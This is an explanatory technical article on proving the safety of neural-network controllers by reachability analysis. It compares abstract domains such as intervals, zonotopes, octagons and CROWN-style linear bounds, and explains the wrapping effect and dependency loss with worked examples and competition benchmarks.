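# How the choice of abstract domain trades precision against cost when verifying learned controllers

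## Verifying a learned controller with sets of states

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It reads the system's state and outputs a control action, such as an acceleration for a car or a torque for a pendulum. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning or by making it imitate a conventional controller. Verifying it means proving mathematically that the system avoids unsafe states, or reaches a goal, from every starting state in a given range. A common method is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach, then check that the set contains no unsafe states.

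The set needs a shape that a computer can store. Boxes are quick to compute with but usually fit badly, while more complex shapes fit better but take longer. Researchers disagree about which shape to use because the choice determines how long a proof takes and often whether one can be found.

### The closed loop

The physical system is called the plant and is described by equations of motion. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the controller a policy. Plant and controller form a closed loop, since each action changes the state that the controller sees next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, gives the plant as ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the list of state variables, ẋ their rate of change and u the action. The network reads the state at fixed intervals, and the action stays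 constant between readings while the state keeps changing.

One of the competition's benchmarks is adaptive cruise control. Its six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration command. The front car suddenly slows, and the verifier must prove that for the next 5 seconds, during which the controller acts 50 times, the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. The starting states form a box in which the front car's position is between 90 and 110, the rear car's position is between 10 and 11, and each speed lies in a range 0.2 wide.

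Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on how the loop is modelled. One tool in the competition, immrax, treats the network as if it acted continuously. On a pendulum benchmark, that version of the loop violates the specification, while three other tools prove the specification for the version in which the network acts at fixed intervals. A proof therefore applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Modellers who doubt their equations can add a bounded disturbance, as the competition's unicycle benchmark does with an error term between −0.0001 and 0.0001.

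### Why simulation cannot settle the claim

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state. The cruise-control box holds infinitely many starting states, so even a million safe runs leave almost all of them untested. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Falsification, a deliberate search for a starting state that leads to failure, finds bugs better than random runs do, but as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, it offers no guarantee.

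Simulation can disprove a claim about all trajectories by finding one that violates it. The tool JuliaReach refuted the competition's airplane benchmark with a simulation that started from the highest value of every coordinate and reached a violation within seven control periods. Because a simulator solves the equations numerically and makes small errors, the tool CORA recomputes a failing run with a guaranteed enclosure around it before reporting a violation.

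The reachable set does for safety what the bad trajectory does for danger. It contains all states that the loop can occupy at a given time, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed disturbance. If it misses the danger at every moment up to the horizon, the length of time that the claim covers, then the claim holds for all the starting states at once. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give a procedure that most tools follow in some version. For each control period:

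1. Push the current set of states through the network, which gives a set of possible actions.
2. Join states and actions into one set.
3. Let the plant's equations act on the joint set for one period, with the extra equation u̇ = 0 to keep the action constant.
4. Drop the action coordinates. What remains is the set that the network reads next.

Verifying the cruise control takes 50 rounds. Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for nonlinear plants in general, so each round produces an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and possibly more. Any excess carries into the next round, and enclosing the set in a poorly fitting shape each time adds more (the wrapping effect).

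### Abstract domains, soundness and false alarms

The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to analyse computer programs and which was later applied to neural networks. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) describes it as doing a proof at a level that leaves out irrelevant details. For a controller, the irrelevant detail is the state's exact position within a region.

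An abstract domain is a family of shapes for enclosing sets of states, together with rules for computing on those shapes. Each rule is an abstract transformer: it turns an enclosure of an operation's inputs into an enclosure of its outputs. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, set out how this works on a network. One picks a domain, finds a transformer for every layer, and chains the transformers in the order of the layers. Write X for the true input set, α for the step that encloses it in a shape, N♯ for the chain of transformers and γ for the step that turns a shape back into a set of points. Then the outputs N(X) of the real network satisfy

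N(X) ⊆ γ(N♯(α(X))).

Each step encloses every point it should, so the whole sequence does too. The classical theory requires a domain ordered so that any collection of shapes has a tightest common enclosure. Some of the most useful domains lack this property, but the method still works on them if each operation has a transformer that loses no points.

Interval rules are simple. If a neuron's input lies between a and b, the output of the ReLU activation, max(0, x), lies between max(0, a) and max(0, b). This is the tightest possible interval, but a chain of such rules can still lose a lot of precision. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2] because it treats the two terms as independent. Intervals therefore cannot prove a safety claim that the result stays below 1, even though the claim is true.

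A failure of this kind is a false alarm, in which the computed set includes an unsafe state but the true set does not. A sound method never makes the opposite error of reporting an unsafe system as safe. Cousot explains that no automatic tool for analysing programs can always finish, never be wrong and prove every nontrivial true claim. Designers of controller verifiers mostly give up the last of these and accept false alarms. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also break soundness. PyRAT stays sound by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, but it does this only on an ordinary processor, and users can switch it off for speed.

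A verifier therefore returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the computed set met the specification throughout. "Falsified" means that some concrete trajectory violates the specification. "Unknown" covers everything else. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states that an inconclusive result does not imply an unsafe system. In the competition, tools sometimes returned different verdicts on the same system. On a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown", while JuliaReach and a fourth tool, CROWN-Reach, proved the controller safe. On a quadrotor, JuliaReach returned "unknown", while CORA produced a proof.

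Imprecision can also lead to a weaker theorem. JuliaReach did prove the quadrotor claim for a starting box one-hundredth as wide in each of the six coordinates that vary.

### Claims about the network and claims about the loop

Some safety claims are open-loop, meaning they concern only a single pass through the network. One standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. It states that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. A verifier can check this claim without a model of the plant, which here would describe how the aircraft move.

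The competition also includes VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu whose networks issue an advisory to climb or descend every second. The closed-loop property to verify is that the two aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten steps. Proving it requires the equations of flight and an assumption about how hard the pilot responds. The result also depends on the starting conditions. With the same networks, the tools prove the property for an initial climb rate of −19.5 and refute it for −28.5.

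Open-loop proofs do not prove that the closed-loop system is safe. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation, because small errors compound. Tools for the open-loop problem are also more mature. In the 2026 competition, no controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation.

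### Why exact answers are expensive

The problem is hard even without the plant. Deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input in one given set to an output in another is NP-complete, which means that a proposed example of such an input can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues gave a proof in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in it.

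A ReLU neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once that choice is fixed for every neuron, the network becomes a linear function and the verification question becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is finding the right on/off pattern, since v neurons have 2^v patterns. To show that no shortcut is likely, Sälzer and Lange build networks that evaluate logical formulas. For inputs of 0 or 1, the expression 1 − x acts as "not", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) acts as a three-way "or". Another component forces the inputs to be 0 or 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is a well-known hard problem. Verification is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

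The cruise-control network has 100 neurons, hence up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. In practice there are usually fewer cases to check, because only unstable neurons, those whose input can be positive or negative within the set, need a case distinction. Having few inputs also limits the number of cases. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), an ℓ-layer network with d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. This bound is polynomial in n when the depth and number of inputs are fixed, and many controllers have only a handful of inputs.

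But a controller runs repeatedly. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early methods computed the network's output set exactly as a union of pieces, but the number of pieces grew rapidly from one control period to the next. The methods then had to merge the pieces into convex hulls or boxes, which often reintroduced large over-approximations. Most verifiers therefore accept some approximation from the start, and the practical question is how much precision is worth the added computation.

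### Precision and cost

Precision can be measured by the excess size of the computed set or by the share of "unknown" verdicts. The true set usually can't be computed, so researchers compare the volumes of the sets that different tools produce for the same system. The two measures can disagree. Akinwande and colleagues compared their own tool, CLIPPER, with CORA and four others on 12 instances. CORA produced the smallest final set on six and completed eight, while CLIPPER produced the smallest on only two but completed ten. Volume can also mislead because a long, thin set can have almost no volume and still extend into the danger region.

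Cost means time and memory, and especially how fast both grow with the number of state variables, the number of neurons and the horizon. Running times are a slightly misleading measure because, as Sasaki and colleagues warn, they partly reflect each tool's programming language. A faster language does less to offset growth. The competition's cart-pole benchmark, for example, has a control period of 0.02 seconds and a horizon of 10 seconds, or 500 rounds. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after its developers shrank the starting box to 40% of its width in every dimension.

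The tradeoff between precision and computation time is sometimes measurable. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues bounded the same equations of motion in three ways. The fastest took 12 seconds. The other two each took 88 seconds and gave a set with less than a third of the volume. Whether the extra 76 seconds are worthwhile depends on the claim being verified, and they are unnecessary if the looser set already clears the obstacle.

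### The competing positions

Some researchers favour using many sets that each take little compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, treats computing the exact next set as generally intractable and instead computes guaranteed bounds on each state variable at every step. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the starting set and analyses the pieces in parallel. Proponents of zonotopes argue that it is better to preserve the correlations between variables from the start. Zonotopes let several quantities share the same source of variation, so x − x comes out as exactly 0.

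Octagons and template polyhedra assume that the user knows which directions matter. In the cruise control, the gap between the cars matters far more than either position, and a template can bound the gap directly. Some researchers still use exact sets when the system is small enough. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives exact sets over five steps for a spring-and-damper system with four state variables, modelled and controlled by recurrent networks of 4 and 8 units.

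Kochdumper and colleagues argue against using any convex shape, because networks and nonlinear plants bend sets, and no convex shape fits a bent set closely. They instead represent sets with polynomials throughout the loop. Some tools combine these approaches, such as CROWN-Reach, which uses linear bounds for the network and polynomials for the plant.

The last approach changes the controller instead of the verifier. In the competition's navigation benchmark, a robot drives around an obstacle under the control of one of two networks of the same size. One network was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved both safe, but the proof for the first network took 412 seconds and required repeated splitting, while the proof for the second took 2.3 seconds.

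## How errors grow from step to step

If the computed set has half-width w, one round of the verification procedure often turns it into roughly

w′ = λw + δ,

where δ is the new error from that round and λ is the factor by which the round stretches everything it receives, old errors included. With λ = 0.5, a new error of 0.01 per round never adds up to more than 0.02. With λ = 1.5, the same error adds up to more than 1.1 after ten rounds. Even λ = 1.01 multiplies the starting width by about 145 over the 500 rounds of the cart-pole benchmark.

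Some of this stretching is real, and no choice of shape can remove it. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, works through the recurrence Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁. If I₀ lies between 0.63 and 0.64, then after seven steps the interval is [−39.6, 10.8]. That answer is exact, because step n multiplies the width by n, so an uncertainty of 0.01 grows to 50.4.

A better method can reduce growth from four sources. Dependency loss comes from treating related quantities as independent. Relaxation error comes from replacing an activation function with a simpler region around its graph. The wrapping effect comes from re-enclosing a set in a shape that fits it badly. Conversion error arises when the verifier uses one kind of shape for the network and another for the plant.

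### A stable loop that looks unstable

A loop with a single state variable is enough to show dependency loss. The controller has two ReLU neurons, and the plant adds the action to the state:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

x′ = x + u

The starting states are [−1, 1]. For positive x the second ReLU outputs zero, so u = −0.5x. For negative x the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x, so again u = −0.5x. The loop therefore halves its state at every step. The reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5] after one step and about [−0.001, 0.001] after ten.

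Interval arithmetic gives a very different result:

1. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie in [0, 1].
2. The two terms of u lie in [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5].
3. The next state lies in [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The next step gives [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the interval is about [−58, 58]. The claim that x never leaves [−2, 2] is true, but the interval method raises a false alarm at the second step.

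The error comes from the addition, not from the network analysis, because [−0.5, 0.5] is the exact range of the controller's actions. Interval arithmetic allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the controller outputs −0.5 at that state. The pairs (x, u) that can occur form a line segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5), but the two intervals describe the whole 2-by-1 rectangle around it. A more precise network verifier would not help if it still returned only a range for u.

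The same thing happens with any update of the form "old state plus change". Interval addition adds the widths, so the new interval is never narrower than the old one, however strongly the controller pulls the state back. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) points out that the enclosures from the earliest interval method for differential equations also only get wider.

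Sometimes rewriting the formula removes the problem. Neher and colleagues take x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The true range is [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic gives [1/3, 1] because x occurs twice. The equivalent formula 1 − 1/(1 + x) contains x only once, and its interval result is exact. Similarly, the loop's x + u can be simplified to 0.5x, but this requires a formula for u in terms of x. A trained network with a hundred neurons rarely has a short exact formula, so verifiers use an approximate one with a bounded error.

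### Relaxing the activation functions

One way to get such a formula is to replace each activation function with a straight line plus an error term. The graph of ReLU has a kink at zero, and over [−w, w] the narrowest straight strip that contains it is w/2 high, which is 0.5 when w = 1. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and the line fits exactly.

Relaxation error therefore depends on the set the verifier propagates. A wider set makes more neurons unstable and their strips taller, which widens the set further. This feedback is one reason a verifier can run well for many rounds and then fail within a few.

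Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid curve, so a straight-line approximation of them has some error. On narrow sets this error shrinks with the square of the width, so halving the width cuts the error to about a quarter. An unstable ReLU has a kink inside its input range, and when that range is centred on zero, halving its width only halves the error.

Polynomials follow a curve more closely than lines do, but how closely depends on the kind of polynomial. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which match a function's value and derivatives at a single point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that for functions such as the sigmoid, no Taylor polynomial of any degree gives a usable bound once the set exceeds a certain width. That width shrinks as the sigmoid gets sharper. Chebyshev polynomials,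 which fit the function over the whole interval, have no such limit. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true set, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide. That function is a textbook bad case for Taylor polynomials, but Xie and Alanwar also found closed loops in which changing only the polynomial changed the verification result from "unknown" to proved.

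The plant's equations need similar treatment wherever they contain a sine, a quotient or another nonlinear term.

### The rotating square

The wrapping effect can occur even when the plant is linear and there is no network. For example, a plant might rotate its state, a point (x, y), about the origin by an angle t at each step, as a frictionless oscillator does when position and velocity are suitably scaled. The true reachable set rotates without changing size.

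A system rotates the point (x, y) by an angle t at each step, and x and y both start between −1 and 1. After one step the first coordinate is x·cos t + y·sin t, which can be as large as |cos t| + |sin t|. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has that half-width. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that the true set never reached, so the width grows by the same factor again.

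With steps of 45 degrees, the factor is √2, and the eight steps of a full turn make the box 16 times as wide. Steps of 10 degrees have a smaller factor, about 1.158, but a full turn takes 36 of them, and the box becomes about 199 times as wide.

A regular octagon fits better. When it rotates by an angle t of up to 45 degrees, enclosing it in a new octagon with the original side directions multiplies its size by cos t + tan(22.5°)·sin t, which is about 1.057 for a 10-degree step. The table gives the growth over one full rotation.

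| Angle per step | Steps per turn | Box | Octagon | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 | 12.7 | 1 |
| limit of ever smaller steps | – | 535 | 13.5 | 1 |

A zonotope does not grow when it is turned. The verifier stores the square as a centre and two generators, one along each axis, and turns the square by turning the generators. The result is again a zonotope, so the verifier does not have to enclose it in a new shape. After a full turn the generators are back where they started, apart from rounding errors.

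The box column shows that shorter steps can make the result worse. For a small rotation of t radians per step, each re-boxing multiplies the width by about 1 + t, and a full turn takes 2π/t steps. As t shrinks, the total growth over a full turn approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. In numerical simulation, by contrast, shorter steps usually improve accuracy.

Long steps lose precision too, because the error of approximating a nonlinear plant grows with the length of the step. A verifier that re-boxes its sets therefore does best with steps of intermediate length. The control period also limits the choice of step, because the set has to pass through the network once per period. A controller that acts twice as often needs twice as many passes for the same horizon.

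Neher and colleagues describe the effect for linear plants in general. If one step multiplies the state by a matrix T, the true set after k steps depends on Tᵏ, but the widths of the boxes depend on |T|ᵏ, where |T| is T with all minus signs removed. In a rotation, the minus sign keeps the state from growing. The eigenvalues of T all have size 1, but the largest eigenvalue of |T| is |cos t| + |sin t|, the growth factor of the box.

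Network layers also multiply by matrices, so wrapping occurs inside the controller too. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) gives an example of a layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ for x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both results lie in [−3, 3], but they cannot both be 3, because that would require x₁ = 3, which is outside its range. If the next layer adds the two results, the true sum is 2x₁, which is at most 4, but the box gives an upper bound of 6.

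The effect is stronger in wide layers. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analyse layers that apply random rotations in n dimensions, with no activation functions, in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*. Enclosing the output in a box after each layer multiplies the width by about √(2n/π). After five layers of 20 neurons, the size of the cruise-control network, the box is roughly 600 times as wide as the input box, while the tightest box around the true output is only about 3.6 times as wide. Trained networks are not random rotations, so their growth can be quite different.

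### Passing sets between network and plant

Many verifiers combine two existing programs, one for the network and one for the plant. NNV, for example, combined star sets for ReLU networks with CORA's methods for nonlinear plants. Each program may be precise by itself, but the verifier has to pass sets between them twice per control period.

Passing a set to the program that analyzes the network can add error because of the set's shape. If the program accepts only convex sets, the hollow side of a crescent has to be filled in, and the lost precision can be large, as measurements on benchmark systems show.

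The other problem is lost dependencies. Suppose the network program in the one-dimensional loop has worked out internally that u is close to −0.5x. If it passes only the range [−0.5, 0.5] to the plant program, the next set is [−1.5, 1.5] again, so the network analysis has gained nothing. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, found this loss in several combined tools, including NNV. One later design passed zonotopes instead of boxes between the programs, which preserved relations among the state variables but still lost the relation between the network's input and output.

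Even if every step uses zonotopes, a program that treats two of them as plain sets loses the information that they vary together, and x − x for x in [−1, 1] again comes out as [−2, 2]. The method of Trapiello and colleagues gives every source of variation a unique label and combines generators with the same label before computing any range. The labels stay attached through network and plant for as many steps as the computation runs.

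However, every new relaxation error needs a new label, so the list keeps growing. To limit computing time, the method merges the least important labels into a single new independent one. This loses the dependencies the merged labels tracked, so the user still has to choose between precision and computing time, but now has some control over which dependencies are lost first.

### Remedies since the 1960s

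Interval analysis began as a way to check computers' arithmetic. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ramon Moore wanted programs to bound their own rounding and approximation errors, with no analysis by hand. Computing these bounds made programs much slower. For a problem about three bodies moving under gravity, a step with guaranteed error bounds took about 5 seconds on an IBM 7094, compared with about 0.1 seconds without them.

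Neher and colleagues credit Moore with first observing the wrapping effect, in 1965. In a 1968 paper, he explains it with a rotating rectangle whose enclosing boxes can grow to any width. As a remedy, he lets the coordinate system move with the solution. The program computes an approximate trajectory and a matrix that describes how nearby trajectories move relative to it. The box then only has to contain the deviation from that trajectory, measured in the moving coordinates.

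The first program to use this method made the bounds grow faster. Moore traced this to dependency loss. The new formulas contained terms that should have cancelled but no longer did once the program had replaced the variables with intervals. He had to cancel them by hand before running the program.

With that correction, the error bounds for the sine and cosine equations grew about 15-fold between x = 3 and x = 9, compared with 420-fold in fixed coordinates. The 420-fold growth agrees well with the rotation example. These equations rotate the state by one radian per unit of x, so growth over this interval approaches e⁶, or about 403, as the steps shrink. New errors along the way probably account for the rest. Moore already expected that an automatic version would help compute "reachable sets" in control theory. He also mentioned the mathematician William Kahan's suggestion to use ellipsoids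 instead of boxes.

The parallelepiped method is a simple form of moving coordinates. It stores the set as a slanted box, given by a centre plus a matrix A times an ordinary box. A linear plant step T replaces A by TA without wrapping the main set. Only the small new error from each step has to be fitted into the slanted shape.

That fitting goes wrong when the plant shrinks some directions faster than others, because the edges of the slanted box all turn towards the slowest-shrinking direction. If one direction keeps 90% of its length per step and another keeps 50%, the shape is more than 100,000 times as long as it is wide after 20 steps. A shape this thin has to become far longer to cover even a small error that sticks out sideways. According to Neher and colleagues, the method works well only if all eigenvalues of T have the same magnitude, and it usually breaks down. Rotations meet this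 condition, but most controlled systems don't, because some of their motions die out faster than others.

Rudolf Lohner, at the University of Karlsruhe, solved this problem in the 1980s. His method encloses the slanted box in a tilted rectangular box, with the longest edges of the two aligned. The rectangular box's axes stay perpendicular, so they cannot collapse into one direction. Each step still adds some wrapping, but much less than a needle-shaped box with sharp corners would. Tools for differential equations still use the method.

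Lohner's sets have as many edge directions as the state has variables. Kühn (1998) removed that restriction in *Rigorously computed orbits of dynamical systems without the wrapping effect* by using zonotopes, which can give a new error its own generators instead of fitting it along the existing edges. A zonotope of high enough order makes the wrapping effect as small as one likes, so the title slightly overstates the result. The order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, so reducing the wrapping effect requires storing and multiplying more numbers at every step.

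Unlike in differential equations, the number of variables in a neural network changes from layer to layer, so a moving coordinate system has to change its dimension. ReLU also has a kink, while the older methods were designed for smooth functions. Krukowski and colleagues adapted both approaches, Lohner-style coordinates and affine arithmetic (which amounts to zonotopes with labelled generators), and compared them on networks without a plant. The bounds were about equally tight, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks because the moving coordinates require multiplying large, dense matrices. However, the amount of computation affine arithmetic needs is hard to predict, since every unstable neuron adds another error variable.

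## The case for cheap sets: intervals and linear bounds

Some researchers avoid the unpredictable running time of labelled generators by keeping each set as simple as possible, usually a box, and using the time saved to run many small analyses at once. Boxes suit this because they all go through the same sequence of operations, and a graphics processor (GPU) can perform each operation on thousands of boxes at once.

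Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois develops the network verifier α,β-CROWN on this principle, and Samuel Coogan and Akash Harapanahalli at Georgia Tech develop immrax. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, exact solvers and semidefinite programming scale poorly partly because they make little use of GPUs. α,β-CROWN can bound a function on tens of thousands of boxes at once. Its bounds are coarse, but they tighten as the boxes shrink and are often good enough on tiny boxes.

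### Intervals through a layer

A network layer computes Wx + b and then applies the activation function. Interval propagation stores the input box as a centre c and a radius r, with one number per coordinate in each. The box after the linear part is

c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The centre passes through like an ordinary input, while the radii always add up, since each input could err in the worst direction. For ReLU, the verifier computes the endpoints c′ − r′ and c′ + r′ and replaces negative ones with zero.

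If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], the resulting interval has centre 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and radius 2 + 1 = 3. The activation's input therefore lies in [−2, 4] and its output in [0, 4].

Interval analysis takes two matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one for running the network. The cruise-control network has five inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, so one run takes 1,720 multiplications and one interval analysis takes 3,440. This count doesn't depend on the width of the box or the number of unstable neurons. The drawback is dependency loss, which made the stable one-dimensional loop appear to grow by half at every step.

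### Two lines per neuron

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a year later, avoid much of this loss. Both enclose each activation between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope α from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no relaxation.

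The verifier then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with the neuron's upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. It then computes the function's maximum over the input box. Because the box is not used until this last step, terms can cancel as they do in ordinary algebra.

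Working forwards is less precise because a forward method has to relax each layer without accounting for whether later layers will add or subtract the result. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) attributes the accumulated error of forward linear bounds to this limitation, and describes backward bounds as often much tighter for a moderate amount of extra computation.

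The lines depend on l and u, so every neuron needs bounds on its input first. Interval propagation computes them quickly, but running the backward procedure on each neuron, as if it were the output, gives tighter ones. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give CROWN's complexity as on the order of k²N³ for k layers of N neurons. Interval propagation is on the order of kN², so for a network the size of the cruise controller, linear bounds take roughly 100 times as much computation, which is still a small fraction of a second.

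### The one-dimensional loop again

In the loop from the previous section, the next state is

x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

with x in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable. For an upper bound on x′, the first ReLU has a negative weight and gets its lower line, αx. The second has a positive weight and gets its upper line, 0.5 − 0.5x. Substituting both gives

x′ ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

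The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. By symmetry, the lower bound is the negative of that. A slope of 0 gives a radius of 1.0, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.75, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5, which is the true radius.

Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, the verifier can search for the best one. α-CROWN does this by gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each slope would affect the bound, adjusts the slopes and repeats. It can stop at any time because every intermediate bound is valid. In this loop the bound falls steadily until α reaches 1. A real network has a separate slope for every unstable neuron, and the slopes that suit the upper bound of one output may give a loose bound on another, so each bound can need its own optimisation.

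The optimised bound is tight only at the endpoint that determines the range. With α = 1, the upper line is 0.25x + 0.25, which meets the true function, 0.5x, at x = 1 but lies 0.5 above it at x = −1.

Optimising the bounds also takes time. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compares verifiers on a controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, without a plant. α-CROWN took about 3.6 seconds, while CORA's zonotopes took 0.19. Semidefinite programming, which takes much more computation, gave bounds only about 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. In the paper's other tests, α-CROWN's running time rose from about 3.3 seconds at depth 2 to 23.2 at depth 6, but hardly changed with the number of inputs or the layer width. Optimised linear bounds can therefore be slow for a single query about a small network, and they make more sense when the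 verifier has thousands of boxes to process together.

### Splitting the interval

Plain intervals can also approach the true answer if the verifier cuts the starting set into pieces. Suppose it cuts [−1, 1] into 2m equal pieces, each 1/m wide. No piece then has zero in its interior, so both neurons are stable on every piece. On the outermost piece, from 1 − 1/m to 1, the action is at most −0.5(1 − 1/m), and the next state is at most

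1 − 0.5(1 − 1/m) = 0.5 + 0.5/m.

Two pieces give a radius of 1.0, four give 0.75, and 100 give 0.51. Four interval analyses thus give the same radius as one zonotope analysis.

The benefit wears off unless the verifier keeps splitting. Each step halves the centre of a piece but multiplies its width by 1.5. After ten steps, 100 pieces that were never split again cover about [−0.58, 0.58], far more than the true set. Jafarpour and colleagues' algorithm instead encloses all the pieces in one box after each step, then splits that box. The table uses this scheme for the split intervals.

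| Method | Radius after 1 step | Radius after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, 1 piece | 1.5 | 58 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Intervals, 4 pieces | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Intervals, 100 pieces | 0.51 | 0.0012 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Splitting the range of one state variable into 100 pieces takes very little computation. But splitting each variable's range into four pieces produces 4,096 boxes for six variables and nearly 17 million for twelve, so verifiers for larger systems have to split selectively.

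### Plant and network as one graph

The calculation above worked because it treated the controller and the plant's addition x + u as a single formula. α,β-CROWN does this in general. It takes as input a computation graph, a chain of elementary operations such as additions, products and activations, and the user appends the plant's equations to the network.

Each plant operation needs its own pair of linear bounds. Where a sine curves in only one direction, a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. Products have standard bounds known as McCormick envelopes. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, the plant multiplies speed v by the cosine c of the heading. If v lies in [1, 2] and c in [0.5, 1], then

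0.5v + c − 0.5 ≤ vc ≤ 0.5v + 2c − 1.

Backward substitution then runs from the next state through the plant and the network to the current state, preserving how the action depends on the current state. This produces a box of next states, which becomes the input for the next step. The method works directly for discrete-time plants but needs an addition for continuous-time ones.

### Moving the faces of a box

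immrax deals with continuous time by turning the box itself into a moving object. A trajectory can only leave a box through one of its faces. To keep every trajectory inside, the upper face of a coordinate must therefore move up at least as fast as that coordinate can rise at any state on the face. The same holds for the lower faces, in the other direction.

Applying this rule to all faces gives a system of differential equations with 2n variables, a lower and an upper bound for each of the n state variables. Coogan's group calls this the embedding system. A single solution encloses all trajectories of the original system.

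The embedding system computes the rate of change on each face of the box separately. For the plant ẋ = −x and the box [−1, 1], the upper face is the point x = 1, where the state falls at rate 1. The lower face moves up at the same rate, so the box shrinks exactly as fast as the true set. The usual interval formula, which adds the change to the old state, gives [−1.1, 1.1] after a step of 0.1, so the box grows.

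Wrapping still occurs, however. If the plant rotates its state, the corners push the faces outwards, and the box grows about 535-fold with each full rotation, as it does when re-boxed at ever smaller steps.

The rates also depend on the controller. Jafarpour and colleagues compare three ways of bounding it:

- Compute the range of actions over the whole box and use it for every face.
- Run CROWN separately for each face, which takes 2n runs per step.
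- Run CROWN once on the whole box and evaluate the resulting lines on each face.

They tested all three methods on a vehicle that steers around a circular obstacle. Its controller has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and imitates a conventional planner. Using one range for every face gave by far the largest sets. The other two methods gave sets similar in size to each other, but running CROWN once was about as fast as using one range, while running it for every face took much longer. Most of the precision therefore came from keeping the linear bounds, which added almost no computing time once CROWN had computed them.

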